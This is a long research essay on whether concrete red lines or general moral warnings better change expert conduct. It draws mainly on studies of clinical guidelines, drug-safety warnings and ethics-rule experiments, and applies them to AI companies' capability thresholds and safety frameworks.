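# Do concrete red lines change expert behaviour more than general moral warnings?

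## What is being compared, and how a change in conduct is measured

Professional bodies, governments and companies use two kinds of warning to steer experts away from dangerous conduct. A general moral warning appeals to responsibility, safety or conscience and leaves the expert to work out what that requires. A red line is a limit set in advance that specifies an act or condition and what must or must not happen once anyone reaches it. Medicine, engineering, laboratory science, armies and arms control have long used both. Since 2023 AI companies have written red lines for themselves, mostly as capability thresholds, which are levels of ability in an AI model at which a company says it will add protections, delay or stop. Much of the evidence about which kind of warning changes expert behaviour more comes from the older professions.

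Take the danger that an AI model could coach an untrained person through making a biological weapon. A moral warning about it might run:

> People who build powerful AI have a grave responsibility and must take the greatest care that their models never help anyone cause mass harm.

A red line about the same danger might run:

> If tests show that the model gives people without specialist training a substantial chance of producing a biological weapon, the company will not release the model until outside testers have tried and failed to get that help from it. The head of safety decides whether the test results meet this condition.

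The red line has a trigger (the test result), an action (no release until the outside testers fail) and a decider. The trigger and safeguard follow a worked example in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024); the decider is invented. A developer could endorse the moral warning and still release the model, and nobody could identify a breach.

The red line is still less exact than it looks, because somebody has to judge what counts as a "substantial chance". In the ideal test, amateurs would try to build and release a real weapon with the model's help. Nobody can run that test, so testers mostly set easier tasks, such as questions about biology and chemistry, and use the scores to judge whether the model has crossed the line. Concrete red lines and general moral warnings are two ends of a scale, and most real limits fall between them.

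### Rules and standards

Lawyers have long argued about this scale under the names "rule" and "standard". "Do not exceed 50 kilometres an hour" is a rule, while "Drive at a reasonable speed" is a standard. The legal economist Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguished the two by when their content is decided. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before anyone acts, while a court or an official decides what a standard requires afterwards, when a particular driver's speed is in dispute.

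Timing determines who pays for working out the right answer. The author of a rule has to study the problem in advance, which makes rules expensive to write. A standard is cheap to write, but every driver, adviser and judge who meets it has to think the question through again. Suppose a rule costs 100,000 dollars more to write than the matching standard and saves 500 dollars each time somebody applies it. The rule pays for itself after 200 applications. In general, a rule is the cheaper choice when

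*n* > (*W*ᵣ − *W*ₛ) / (*a*ₛ − *a*ᵣ),

where *n* is the number of times the question comes up, *W* is the cost of writing the rule (r) or the standard (s), and *a* is the cost of applying it once. Rules therefore suit situations that recur often in much the same form. Standards suit rare and varied ones, where a lawmaker would spend heavily on cases that may never arise.

Kaplow also predicts that people are more likely to act on the law when they can easily find out what it requires, so their behaviour should track a rule more closely than a standard whose content is decided only after they act. This is probably the best theoretical reason to expect red lines to outperform moral warnings. It assumes that people look up the rule, remember it and have some reason to comply.

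*General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 2012) separates how finely a law distinguishes between kinds of behaviour from when the law is given that detail. A single speed limit for every road is a crude rule. It penalises a safe driver on an empty motorway and permits a reckless one in fog. A more detailed rule, such as a table of limits by road, weather and vehicle, can reduce these errors without becoming a standard.

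AI companies face the same choice when they write a safety framework, a published document that sets out which dangerous abilities a company will test its models for, what level of ability counts as a threshold, which safeguards then apply and who decides. The first appeared in September 2023. By December 2025 twelve companies had published one, and nine of the twelve documents contained capability thresholds, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by the evaluation group METR. Many of the promises are if-then commitments, of the form "if a model can do X, we will have Y in place first". Companies began publishing frameworks voluntarily, but California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to publish one, comply with it and describe their thresholds in it. The law leaves the content of those thresholds to the developer, and the state is still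 working out how to implement it (Ziosi et al., *Trust but Verify*, 2026). Companies must therefore decide how much to specify now about abilities that a model may not yet have and that existing tests measure only roughly. Microsoft kept its thresholds qualitative to stay flexible. An earlier Anthropic policy, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), deferred some thresholds to a later version.

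A company releases only a few major models a year, and each differs from the last, which favours a standard over a rule. But a standard comes too late to prevent a catastrophe if its requirements are settled only afterwards. In practice, the company's own executives would decide what the standard requires, and they would do so shortly before a release, when delay is most expensive. They also know better than any outsider what a safeguard would cost them, and a standard lets them use that knowledge.

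### Four ingredients of a concrete limit

People who call a limit "concrete" usually mean that it has several properties at once. Four of these matter for the evidence, and each can occur without the others.

- **Specific wording** is precise language. A leaflet can give the exact death rate for a drug and still ask nothing of the doctor who reads it.
- **A named action** tells people what to do or to avoid. "Get a second opinion" names one without settling when it is due.
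- **A measurable trigger** is a condition that two competent observers would judge the same way.
- **Enforcement** means that somebody checks, and that something follows for those who ignore the limit. The law of negligence enforces the vague duty of "reasonable care" with large awards of damages.

Researchers who study medical guidelines have found it useful in practice to separate an action from its trigger. Shiffman, Dixon and colleagues (2005), in *The GuideLine Implementability Appraisal (GLIA)*, built a checklist of 31 questions for finding defects in a guideline before publication. They gave most weight to "executability", whether a recommendation makes clear what to do, and "decidability", whether it makes clear when to do it. They tried the checklist on a draft guideline for children with fluid behind the eardrum, which required clinicians to record certain physical findings at the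 "initial assessment". The reviewers objected that a doctor who sees a child repeatedly may not know which assessment is the initial one. The published version kept the action but changed the trigger to each assessment.

Experts can also recognise which recommendations are easier to carry out. At a 2002 conference, one group experienced in writing guidelines and another experienced in putting them into practice ranked three recommendations in the same order of ease. Both ranked advice on aspirin after a heart attack easiest and a decision procedure for unexplained fainting hardest. Their agreement supports the idea that some instructions are easier to follow than others, but it doesn't show whether doctors then follow them. Shiffman and colleagues called for further evaluation before anyone credited the checklist with improving health.

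The effect of specific wording is hard to separate from the effect of enforcement, because enforcement often depends on specific wording. *Words without action?* (Lomas, 1991) reviewed what happened after panels of medical experts issued consensus recommendations and found little or no evidence that the recommendations by themselves led to action. There were exceptions, among them a Dutch programme, where doctors were already open to change and the message came at the right time from a credible source. But Lomas also saw that precise recommendations could give peer reviewers, certification bodies and insurers the criteria they need to judge doctors. Recommendations may therefore change conduct a great deal once insurers base payment on them, even if sending them to doctors had no effect.

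This is why a before-and-after study of a concrete limit usually cannot show that the wording caused the change. *A successful program to lower cesarean-section rates* (*The New England Journal of Medicine*, 1988) is a good example. It describes an inner-city hospital that set out to reduce caesareans to 11 percent of deliveries. The hospital wrote objective criteria for the four most common reasons to operate, required a second opinion, and reviewed every caesarean and each doctor's rate. Caesareans fell from 17.5 percent of 1,697 deliveries in 1985 to 11.5 percent of 2,301 deliveries in 1987. The doctors took part voluntarily and faced no sanctions, so enforcement meant scrutiny by colleagues.

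The fall is large, and the programme may well have caused it. But the criteria came in together with the second opinion, the review and a public target. Any one of these could have caused most of the fall, or the criteria might have worked only because a reviewer would apply them. A study of this kind compares at most two of the sixteen possible combinations of these four measures. The hospital also handled about 600 more deliveries in the later year, possibly with a different mix of patients. To isolate the effect of the wording, researchers would have to give comparable doctors different texts and keep everything else the same.

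### The ladder of outcomes

Studies of warnings also differ in what they count as success. In *Why Don't Physicians Follow Clinical Practice Guidelines?*, Cabana, Rand and colleagues (1999) organised the barriers that doctors report along a sequence in which a guideline first affects a doctor's knowledge, then attitude, then behaviour, and finally the patient's health. Distinguishing what people say they would do from what they do gives five stages: awareness, attitude, stated intention, conduct and harm avoided. An AI company that publishes a safety framework has reached the stage of stated intention, and it reaches conduct when it delays a release because a model has met a trigger.

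People can stop at any step between learning of a guideline and following it. Cabana and colleagues reviewed 76 articles and found that doctors who know a guideline exists often do not know its contents. Only three surveys had measured both kinds of knowledge, and in all three, not knowing the contents was more common than not knowing the guideline existed. Doctors who know and accept a guideline may still lack the time, equipment or payment to follow it. People can also skip steps, since an employer or insurer can change their behaviour without changing their minds, although Cabana and colleagues thought such changes less likely to last.

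Canada's attempt to reduce caesareans in the 1980s shows how widely measures of a change in conduct can differ. In June 1986 a national consensus conference issued a statement on caesarean birth, which several professional organisations endorsed. Among other things, it recommended that more women with a previous caesarean attempt a vaginal birth, which obstetricians call a trial of labour. *Obstetrical attitudes and practices before and after the Canadian consensus conference statement* (Domnick Pierre, Vayda and colleagues, 1991) describes the statement's guidelines as clear. Researchers surveyed hospitals and obstetricians in Ontario before and after its release and compared the answers with hospital discharge records.

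| Rung | What the Ontario researchers found |
|---|---|
| Awareness | 87 to 94 percent of obstetricians knew of the guidelines, but only 67 percent of answers about their content were correct |
| Attitude | 82.5 to 85 percent agreed with them; attitudes had already matched the recommendations before the release |
| Stated intention | Given hypothetical cases, obstetricians were favourable to a trial of labour |
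| Conduct, as reported | A third of hospitals and obstetricians said they had changed their practice; obstetricians put their caesarean rate for women with a previous caesarean at 61.1 percent, down from 72.2 |
| Conduct, as recorded | Actual caesarean rates were 15 to 49 percent higher than the reported ones, with only a slight change from the earlier upward trend |

The discharge records show that the statement barely altered practice, though the questionnaires alone would have suggested it was a success. This too was a before-and-after comparison, so other pressures may have hidden a small effect. The gap between reported and recorded rates is harder to explain away, because it comes from comparing two accounts of practice after the release and needs no assumption about what would have happened without the statement. It is a good reason to distrust any study of warnings that relies on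 what experts say about themselves.

Domnick Pierre and colleagues considered why the obstetricians' conduct lagged behind their opinions. They found no evidence that hospitals lacked the facilities or had unduly restrictive policies. Possible reasons included convenience, income, fear of lawsuits and the wishes of patients. Obstetricians may also have thought their own patients more complicated than the hypothetical ones. Although the statement set a specific limit, many obstetricians misremembered it, and those who did tended to recall it as more cautious than it was.

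Patient outcomes, at the top of the ladder, can also diverge from conduct. At the inner-city hospital that cut its caesareans, doctors did change what they did, and they did not substitute forceps deliveries, which also fell. Deaths before and shortly after birth did not change significantly, but the share of babies with a low Apgar score, a quick rating of a newborn's condition, rose from 3 to 4.9 percent. The study concluded that the programme had no adverse effect on mother or infant, which seems a generous reading of the Apgar result.

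The Canadian guidelines changed practice more in other settings. A 44-bed rural hospital with nine family physicians adopted them, and its caesarean rate fell from 23 percent in 1985 to 13 percent in 1989. Among women with a previous caesarean who were eligible for a vaginal birth, the rate fell from 93 to 36 percent. This was one small hospital that chose to change, so a controlled trial is more informative. Researchers audited the charts of 3,552 women with a previous caesarean whose doctors had a guideline favouring trial of labour. After two years, doctors who had received audits and feedback on their own practice did no better than the control group. Where a respected colleague had taught the guideline, trials of labour were 46 percent more common and vaginal births 85 percent more common. The recommended actions were the same in every group, so the difference came from how they were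 presented to the doctors.

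## Specific rules and general appeals in controlled tests

Shekelle, Kravitz and colleagues (2000) isolated the effect of wording in *Are Nonspecific Practice Guidelines Potentially Harmful?*, a randomised trial with a random sample of 900 US neurologists, rehabilitation doctors and general internists. The doctors read descriptions of 12 patients with low back pain and said whether they would order electrodiagnostic tests, which measure the electrical activity of nerves and muscles. Such tests are useful for only some of these patients.

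One group received only the descriptions. The other two also received a guideline on when to order the tests. The two versions had similar content, but one made specific recommendations and the other was vaguer. About 71 percent of the doctors replied.

| Text the doctors received | Tests ordered where appropriate | Tests ordered where inappropriate |
|---|---|---|
| No guideline | 77% | 32% |
| Vague guideline | 71% | 32% |
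| Specific guideline | 79% | 26% |

On paper, the vague guideline did harm. Doctors who read it ordered fewer useful tests than doctors who read no guideline, and just as many useless ones. The reason is unclear, because if the guideline had simply made doctors warier of testing, they should have ordered fewer useless tests too.

The specific guideline did better than the vague one for both useful and useless tests. Its lead over no guideline was smaller, at two percentage points for useful tests and six for useless ones. The trial is therefore better evidence against vague guidelines than for specific ones.

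Nobody checked or rewarded the answers, so enforcement cannot explain the difference between the two versions. But this was a vignette study, in which doctors said what they would do in described cases, and it did not measure real test orders. The doctors also received the guideline together with the cases, so they had no chance to forget or misremember it, as many of the Ontario obstetricians did with the caesarean guidelines.

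Experiments of this kind are rare. *How can we improve guideline use?*, a 2011 review, searched for research on which features of guidelines might encourage doctors to use them. It found 18 studies among 1,348 publications, and only one was a randomised trial. Eleven gathered opinions through surveys, expert panels, interviews or focus groups.

### Vague and precise advice in real consultations

Evidence from actual practice comes mainly from studies that compare existing recommendations without changing them. In *Attributes of clinical guidelines that influence use of guidelines in general practice*, Grol, Dalhuijsen and colleagues (1998) followed 61 Dutch general practitioners for three months. After each consultation that fell under one of ten national guidelines, the doctor filled in a form about what they had done. The guidelines dealt with everyday problems such as acne, sore throat,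 high blood pressure and type 2 diabetes.

The team picked 47 recommendations from these guidelines, and four of the researchers rated each one on a list of attributes. The analysis used twelve of these attributes. The doctors followed the recommendations in 61 percent of 12,880 decisions, but the rate varied widely with the kind of recommendation.

| Attribute of the recommendation | Followed when it had the attribute | Followed when it did not |
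|---|---|---|
| Vague and not specific | 36% | 67% |
| Controversial | 35% | 68% |
| Demands a change of routine | 44% | 67% |
| Based on research evidence | 71% | 57% |

The 31-point gap between vague and clear recommendations is several times larger than any difference in the American trial, probably in part because vagueness was not assigned at random. Guideline panels may well choose vague words where the evidence is thin or members disagree. Doctors who depart from such advice could be reacting to the weak evidence and might ignore a precise version too.

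Grol and colleagues tried to separate the effects of these attributes statistically. They found that vagueness, controversy and a demand for new routines each had a mainly independent effect, which makes it less likely that controversy alone explains the poor record of vague advice. But a regression can adjust only for what the researchers rated. If vague recommendations also tended to concern harder cases, some of the apparent effect of wording would be due to that difficulty. The researchers said that their results do not allow causal conclusions and called for controlled trials comparing different types of recommendation.

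The study also did not measure what doctors did before the guidelines appeared. A doctor who already treated sore throats as the guideline advises therefore counted as compliant without changing anything, and the researchers thought that some recommendations probably described what doctors were already prepared to do. Doctors' decisions matched clear advice 67 percent of the time, but it is unknown how much of that agreement the guidelines caused.

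The sample is also small. Vagueness is a property of a recommendation, so the comparison rests on 47 recommendations rather than 12,880 independent decisions, and a few unusual ones could shift the averages a long way. The four raters agreed only moderately about which attributes a recommendation had, scoring 0.46 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. They settled the remaining disputes by discussion. If people trained in writing guidelines cannot easily agree on whether a sentence is vague, the line between a concrete limit and a general one is partly a matter of judgement.

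The doctors' own records seem less of a problem. When an independent observer sat in with four of the doctors, their forms and the observer's matched fairly well, with an agreement score of 0.76. But all 61 doctors had shown an interest in the project, so they may have been more willing than most to follow guidelines.

Vagueness, controversy and changed routines together explained 17 percent of the variation in compliance, so a doctor's decision evidently depends on much else. Grice, Lord and colleagues reached a similar view in *Attributes of clinical guidelines and association with uptake*. They screened 2,330 titles and abstracts and found nine studies that had tested whether the features of a recommendation predict its use, and 119 that only discussed the question. In the nine studies, concise and specific recommendations were used more, but the most important factors were whether the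 advice fitted current practice and whether doctors could follow it without new skills or routines.

Specific wording may therefore help least where a limit is most needed, since following an important limit usually means stopping a habit. Grice and colleagues also found that clinicians overwhelmingly want guidelines that can be adapted to patients' needs and preferences. Yet they found that this flexibility had no effect on whether clinicians used the guidelines, so what experts say they want from a text is a poor predictor of which text they will follow.

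### Room for excuses

A doctor who ignores a vague guideline may not know what it requires. Psychologists who study dishonesty have proposed another reason why vague rules fail, which applies to people who know what they should do.

Suppose a supplier offers a purchasing manager free concert tickets, and the company's code of conduct says only "act with integrity". The manager can reason that the tickets hurt nobody, that everyone in the trade accepts them and that good relations with suppliers benefit the company. Psychologists call this moral rationalisation, which lets people do what suits them and still think of themselves as honest. A code that says "do not accept gifts from suppliers" leaves less room for such reasoning.

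Across five studies in *The effect of specific and general rules on ethical decisions*, Mulder, Jordan and Rink (2015) found that specifically worded rules promoted ethical decisions more strongly than generally worded ones. Based on their analysis, they attributed this to people rationalising less.

Mulder and colleagues ruled out two other explanations for the advantage of specific rules. The first was fear of punishment. A breach of "do not accept gifts" is much easier to prove than a failure of integrity, so people might obey the specific rule because they expect to be caught. If so, the advantage should depend on how strongly people expect detection and punishment. The second was that people saw no clear connection between the general rule and the decision in front of them.

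If a specific rule works by taking away excuses, it should have some effect even where no reviewer or insurer enforces it. An AI company that tests its own models against its own thresholds is close to that situation.

In the same experiments, however, specific rules had no effect on decisions they did not explicitly cover, while the effect of the general rule depended less on the kind of behaviour involved. A ban on gifts, for example, may not stop a supplier from offering the manager's daughter a summer job.

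Mulder and colleagues found that adding a general rule to a specific one brought no benefit over the specific rule alone. They suggest that people read the general rule in the light of the specific one. Next to a ban on gifts, "act with integrity" may come to mean little more than "do not accept gifts". The result suggests that a sentence about responsibility at the end of a list of thresholds may do little to cover dangers the list did not foresee.

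*Constraining temptation* (Mulder, Rink and Jordan, 2020) later extended the work to situations where people profit from acting badly. It reported that specific and general rules both weaken the effect of personal gain on unethical behaviour. General appeals therefore have some effect even when people have an incentive to ignore them.

In two vignette experiments reported in *Should Managers Provide General or Specific Ethical Guidelines to Employees*, Hassan, Pandey and Pandey (2021) found that both general and specific guidelines from a manager reduced the likelihood of unethical behaviour, but general ones reduced it more. They had expected specific guidelines to work better, as in the earlier research.

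Participants in the second experiment also explained themselves in their own words, and their answers suggest why. Those who had read specific guidelines used the details to negate ethical concerns or explain them away, while those who had read general guidelines tended to recognise the ethical problem in the case and were less likely to play it down.

Rationalisation thus appears in both sets of experiments, with opposite results, but the two may be compatible. When a case plainly falls under a detailed rule, people have little room to argue that the rule doesn't apply. When the case differs in some respect, they can use the rule's details to argue for an exception, for example that the rule concerns gifts and this is a discount. This account fits the failure of specific rules on acts they did not name. It also fits a summary of Mulder's research published by the University of Groningen,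 which describes specific rules as clearer guidance but adds that they "allow for self-interested rationalization of unethical acts".

If the account is right, the benefit of a specific rule depends on how often real cases match its terms. This is a plausible way to reconcile the findings, but testing it would require an experiment that separately varies the rule's wording and how closely the case fits the rule, which nobody has yet done. Some experiments with accountants found that precise standards backfired, which points to the same danger.

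Neither group's findings have a strong independent replication. In a master's thesis, *The effect of specific rules on leaders' disciplining behavior towards ethical transgressions*, van Hoesel (2017) tried to repeat part of the 2015 work and extend it to leaders deciding whether to discipline an employee. In an online experiment, specific rules made leaders more willing to discipline and less inclined to rationalise, but van Hoesel found no significant effect on leaders in highly competitive markets.

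A null result in one student's experiment may mean only that the sample was too small to detect an effect. Its question is still the right one for AI companies, which set their limits while competing with one another. Earlier research, on which the thesis builds, found that strong competition leads managers to judge misconduct by whether it pays. A rule that works by removing moral excuses may have little effect on a manager who no longer treats the decision as a moral one.

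The effect of a rule also depends on who issues it. In *When Rules Really Make a Difference*, Mulder and Nelissen studied rules that ask people to cooperate for the common good even when this goes against their own interests. Across three studies, such rules strengthened people's sense that they ought to cooperate only when the leader who introduced them was self-sacrificing rather than self-interested. Only self-sacrificing leaders could raise cooperation without perfect monitoring. Employees' response to a company's safety limit may therefore depend partly on whether they think its executives would give up revenue to honour it.

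### A warning joined to a plan

Unlike the experiments on dishonesty, which compare two ways of forbidding something, research on health messages has compared two ways of urging people to act. Some of these studies recorded what people then did.

In *Effects of Fear and Specificity of Recommendation upon Attitudes and behavior*, Leventhal, Singer and Jones (1965) tried to persuade people to get a tetanus injection. The participants were senior students at Yale, where the health centre gave the injections free, according to the consultancy Anecdote. Some read a booklet that described the disease dispassionately, and others read one that described it dramatically. The researchers also gave some students a general recommendation to get the injection and others a specific plan for doing so.

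Students who read the more frightening booklet had more favourable attitudes to the injection and stronger intentions to get it, but they were no more likely to turn up for it than those who read the milder one. Students who received the specific plan got the injection significantly more often than those who did not.

In this experiment, the frightening booklet affected people's stated intentions, while the plan affected their conduct. A survey of intentions alone would have made the booklet look successful and missed the plan's effect.

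However, Leventhal and colleagues found that even with a plan, nobody acted without some level of fear. People apparently needed both a reason to care and a way to act. On this evidence, warnings and concrete instructions complement each other, so treating them as alternatives is partly a mistake.

Sixty years later, Doctor, Kelley and colleagues (2024) tested a similar question on practising clinicians in Los Angeles County in *A randomized trial looking at planning prompts to reduce opioid prescribing*. The county already sent clinicians a letter when one of their patients had died of an opioid overdose. The letter reported the death, gave guidance on careful prescribing and was signed by the county's chief medical examiner. The researchers randomly assigned 541 clinicians to receive either this standard letter or the same letter with an added "if/when-then" plan, which advised clinicians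 to keep the letter's recommendations close when their next patient came in with pain.

Few experiments isolate one part of a concrete limit so cleanly. Both groups learned of a death and received guidance on prescribing, but only one group also had a trigger for using that guidance, the arrival of the next patient in pain.

California requires pharmacies to report every controlled drug they dispense, so the researchers could measure actual prescribing without asking anyone. They converted the opioids into equivalent doses of morphine and compared the year before each clinician's first letter with the period from 4 to 52 weeks after it. The ethics board waived the usual requirement of consent, so the clinicians had not volunteered.

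Opioid doses fell in both groups, but they fell 12.85 percent further among clinicians who received the plan (95 percent confidence interval roughly 7 to 18 percent). Prescriptions of benzodiazepines, sedatives that are dangerous when combined with opioids, fell 8.32 percent further. The advantage had not faded by the second half of the follow-up period.

In the trial's adjusted averages, weekly doses per clinician started near 158 units in both groups and dropped to 103 with the standard letter and 77 with the plan. Doses were therefore a quarter lower with the plan than with the letter. The trial's main result is a smaller difference of 12.85 percent, which is the safer estimate to rely on.

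In more detailed comparisons, the plan reduced the odds that a patient would receive a very high dose, above 90 units a day. It made no significant difference to doses of 50 units or more, or to whether clinicians started new patients on opioids. Clinicians who had lost more than one patient received the letter repeatedly, and among them the plan's advantage grew to 31 percent. However, the researchers added that analysis afterwards, and only 41 opioid prescribers had lost more than one patient. The researchers also could not measure whether the plan reduced overdoses or other harm to patients.

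In an earlier trial by some of the same researchers, clinicians who received the standard letter, which reported a patient's death and gave fairly general guidance, cut their opioid prescribing by 9.7 percent compared with clinicians who received no letter. Adding the plan in the later trial had a further effect of about the same size. No group received the plan without the news of a death, so the later trial cannot show whether clinicians, like the Yale students, need both.

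The added sentence was also much weaker than a red line, because it set no maximum dose, forbade nothing and left each decision to the clinician. The result supports telling experts when to apply a piece of advice, but it provides little evidence about fixing a number in advance.

Explicitly moral messages can also influence professionals. *The effect of moral appeals on influenza vaccination uptake* (2022) describes three field experiments in which health care workers read an appeal stressing the morally relevant consequences of flu vaccination. The first included 569 workers in the United States and Britain. The appeal increased support for making vaccination compulsory, and the study concluded that it can also raise uptake, with the strongest effect among workers who had never had the vaccine.

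These appeals all concerned one familiar act, and everyone who read them knew exactly what to do, so they were not general moral warnings. *The effect of moral appeals on influenza vaccination uptake* shows that a moral reason can strengthen a request that is already concrete.

### From vignettes and volunteers to experts at work

The research on dishonesty applies only partly to expert work. Its participants choose between what is right and what profits them, and the right answer is usually clear. Doctors who depart from a guideline often believe they are serving the patient, and a rule that removes excuses does not address sincere disagreement with the rule itself. The Dutch figures on controversial recommendations suggest that such disagreement matters about as much as vagueness.

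Decisions about AI models combine the two problems. Whether a test result amounts to a "substantial chance" of helping an amateur build a weapon is a hard technical question on which honest people disagree, and the people answering it may gain a great deal from one of the answers. Expertise may make rationalisation easier, because a specialist can find more differences between the case at hand and the one the rule describes. None of these experiments tested that conjecture.

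Vignette studies also measure what people say they would do, which may not match what they actually do. How much this matters depends on the act. In *Cui prodest*, Belle and Cantarelli (2023) measured the vaccination intentions of 13,785 health professionals, citing earlier evidence that intention explained over 60 percent of flu vaccination uptake in such workers. The Ontario obstetricians, however, gave favourable answers about hypothetical patients while their recorded practice hardly changed.

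The difference is understandable, because a flu injection is a single act that the worker controls and can complete in minutes, while lowering a caesarean rate requires an obstetrician to change many decisions, each of which involves other people. Stopping the release of an AI model is far more like lowering a caesarean rate than getting a flu injection.

A vignette study can correctly rank a vague guideline against a specific one even if doctors overstate their good behaviour, as long as they exaggerate equally under both. The comparison misleads only if the wording affects how much they exaggerate, and there is some reason to fear that it does. A written case presents the relevant facts in a few lines, so a doctor with a precise rule can see at once that it applies. At work, somebody has to notice those facts among many other things, or run the test that would reveal them. Vignettes therefore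 probably make precise rules look more effective than they would be in practice.

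## Naming the act to avoid: drug warnings, letters and checklists

Drug regulators often warn doctors about medicines already on sale. Pharmacies and insurers record what doctors prescribe afterwards, so researchers can study how the warnings affect conduct without asking doctors about hypothetical patients. Some warnings ask doctors to be aware of a new risk, while others are more concrete and list drug combinations that no patient should receive.

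The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can warn about a drug by publishing an advisory. The FDA or the manufacturer can also write to prescribers, in what doctors call a "Dear Doctor" letter. The FDA's strongest labelling requirement is a boxed warning, a notice inside a black border on the drug's official label. According to the UConn School of Pharmacy, the text can be no longer than 20 lines and must be in bullet points under a bold heading in capitals. Within that format, a boxed warning may forbid a use, require a blood test or only describe a danger.

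Many of the letters have been hard to use. For *Communicating safety information to physicians* (2005), Mazor, Andrade and colleagues asked ten physicians to rate letters about drugs whose warnings had changed in 2000 and 2001. Their ratings suggested that a quarter of the letters were unclear and that 36 percent made the key information hard to find. Drawing partly on this study, FDA's *Dear Health Care Provider Letters* (2014) advises manufacturers to state near the start what doctors should do, keep to two pages and avoid vague words such as "rare" for how often a side effect occurs. The advice is sensible, but there is little evidence for some of it. Neither the length of a letter nor the position of its key information was correlated with the physicians' ratings, and the ratings do not show whether the letters changed what doctors prescribed.

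The FDA asks manufacturers to check only the most basic outcomes, whether prescribers received a letter and know what it said. A 2010 draft of the guidance also called on manufacturers to assess the impact of some letters. The final version dropped that provision, which the law firm McDermott called controversial in *FDA Releases Final Guidance on "Dear Doctor" Letters*. Most evidence on how the letters affect prescribing comes from independent researchers.

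### Which warnings changed prescribing

*Impact of FDA Risk Communications on Health Care Utilization and Health Behaviors* (Dusetzina, 2011) presents a systematic review of 49 American studies. The review, which appeared in a medical journal in 2012, covered 16 drugs or drug classes, and a third of the studies concerned antidepressants. It grouped the warnings by the action requested of doctors.

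| What the warning asked for | What doctors did |
|---|---|
| Test or monitor patients on the drug | Testing rose little or only briefly, and repeating the warning added little |
| Do not prescribe the drug together with certain others | Such combinations declined, but often only months or years later |
| Do not use the drug in a certain group of patients | Use often fell a great deal in that group, and somewhat in patients who were not at risk |
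| Take general care with the drug | Responses varied widely with the circumstances |

On the whole, the results in the table favour concrete warnings. Dusetzina concluded that doctors were more likely to respond when a warning was specific, when it was repeated and when they had another treatment to offer. But recommendations to test patients did worst, even though a warning like "Check liver enzymes before starting this drug" is specific about what to do and when to do it.

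The review also found that doctors and patients were largely unaware of the specific recommendations. Warnings meant to increase monitoring tended to reduce use of the drug instead. Many doctors had apparently learned that a drug was dangerous but not what to do about it. If so, general alarm caused some of the falls in prescribing that followed specific warnings, and the wording had less effect than those falls suggest.

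A British review allows a more direct comparison between warnings that name an action and warnings that do not. In *Impact of medicines regulatory risk communications in the UK on prescribing*, Weatherburn, Guthrie and colleagues (2020) collected 40 studies of 25 warnings and reanalysed the data from the studies with enough detail. For each warning, they projected the earlier prescribing trend forward 12 months and compared the projection with what doctors prescribed.

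| Regulator's action | Average change in prescribing after 12 months | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrew the drug from sale | −78% | −60 to −96% |
| Restricted or changed its approved uses | −34% | −12 to −55% |
| Asked doctors to "be aware" of a risk, with no recommended action | −11% | −8 to −15% |

The fall after restrictions was three times as large as the fall after "be aware" messages, but wording may not explain the whole difference. Regulators presumably restrict a drug when the danger is greater or the evidence stronger, and doctors would react to that evidence under any wording. The average for restrictions is also imprecise, and its interval overlaps slightly with the one for "be aware" messages. Weatherburn and colleagues judged most of the studies to be at high risk of bias, because academic papers about a danger often come out before the official warning,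 and other measures often follow the warning.

Judging messages by how much total use falls is also a little unfair to the vaguer ones. A regulator that asks doctors to be aware of a risk may want them to choose patients more carefully rather than cut total use by a third. In that case, an 11 percent fall might be about right.

How a warning reached doctors mattered at least as much as what it said. Prescribing fell by an average of 47 percent after direct letters and 13 percent after notices in drug bulletins. When Weatherburn and colleagues looked only at restrictions, the falls were 42 percent after a letter and 17 percent after a bulletin. A restriction printed in a bulletin therefore reduced prescribing little more than the average "be aware" message did. Regulators may save letters for more urgent dangers, so this comparison has the same weakness as the one between types of warning.

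Even direct letters to prescribers often fail. Piening, Reber and colleagues (2012), in *Impact of safety-related regulatory action on drug use in ambulatory care*, followed 58 cases in which Dutch prescribers received a letter. Use of the drug fell in the short term in 28 cases and changed in the long term in only 20, with an average long-term reduction of 26.7 percent. In a separate review the same year, *Impact of safety-related regulatory action on clinical practice*, Piening, Haaijer-Ruskamp and colleagues found that studies which account for earlier trends report more mixed effects than simple before-and-after comparisons. Some of the apparent successes in older research were probably declines that had begun before the warning.

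### Forbidden acts and required tests

A US study of boxed warnings shows the poor record of testing requirements most clearly. In *FDA drug prescribing warnings*, Wagner, Chan and colleagues (2006) used insurance claims from January 1999 to June 2001 for 929,958 people in ten health plans. More than 40 percent received at least one drug with a boxed warning that could apply to them. The researchers checked whether doctors had complied with the warnings for 19 drugs or groups of drugs.

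Doctors' non-compliance with black box warnings ranged from 0.3 to 49.6 percent, according to Relias Media's *Doctors often ignore 'black box' warnings on drugs*. Doctors did best with warnings never to give a drug in pregnancy. Women of childbearing age received almost 79,000 prescriptions for such drugs, of which only 95 may have been during a pregnancy. That is about 0.1 percent, so the published 0.3 percent presumably rests on a different count. Doctors did worst with warnings that called for laboratory tests before treatment. According to *Physician compliance with medication black box warnings is mixed*, a summary of the study, patients did not get the test in nearly half of the 74,666 new courses of treatment that called for one. Patients already on a drug missed the routine test less often, in 13 percent of 51,560 cases.

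Warnings against combining drugs gave mixed results. Doctors almost never prescribed either of two drugs that disturb the heart's rhythm with a medicine its label prohibited. But for four drugs with warnings about combinations, 9 percent of prescriptions coincided with a prohibited drug on the same day.

All of these warnings name an act, so specific wording cannot explain why compliance was nearly perfect in one case and about 50% in another. A better explanation is that some warnings prohibit something and others require extra work. The labels used both approaches to prevent birth defects. Doctors hardly ever prescribed the prohibited drugs to pregnant women, but the pregnancy test was the laboratory test they skipped most often, for example before giving women acitretin, a treatment for severe psoriasis. A doctor who skips the test can prescribe a prohibited drug to a pregnant woman without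 knowing it.

Not prescribing a drug takes no time, and a pharmacist or the patient may catch a mistake. Testing takes more steps: the doctor has to order the test, the patient has to turn up for it, and somebody has to read the result before treatment starts. Most patients whose doctors skip the test come to no harm, so experience gives the doctor little reason to change.

Part of the gap, though, arises because most women of childbearing age are not pregnant at any given time, so even a doctor who had never read the warning would usually comply with it. If 4 percent of those women were pregnant and doctors prescribed without regard to pregnancy, about 3,200 of the 79,000 prescriptions would have fallen during pregnancy. The actual figure of 95 means that doctors were avoiding the drugs, but non-compliance could not have come near 50 percent even if they had ignored the warning. With a required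 test, by contrast, doctors can fail to comply on every new prescription. Insurance claims may also miss some tests that a clinic carried out but did not bill separately.

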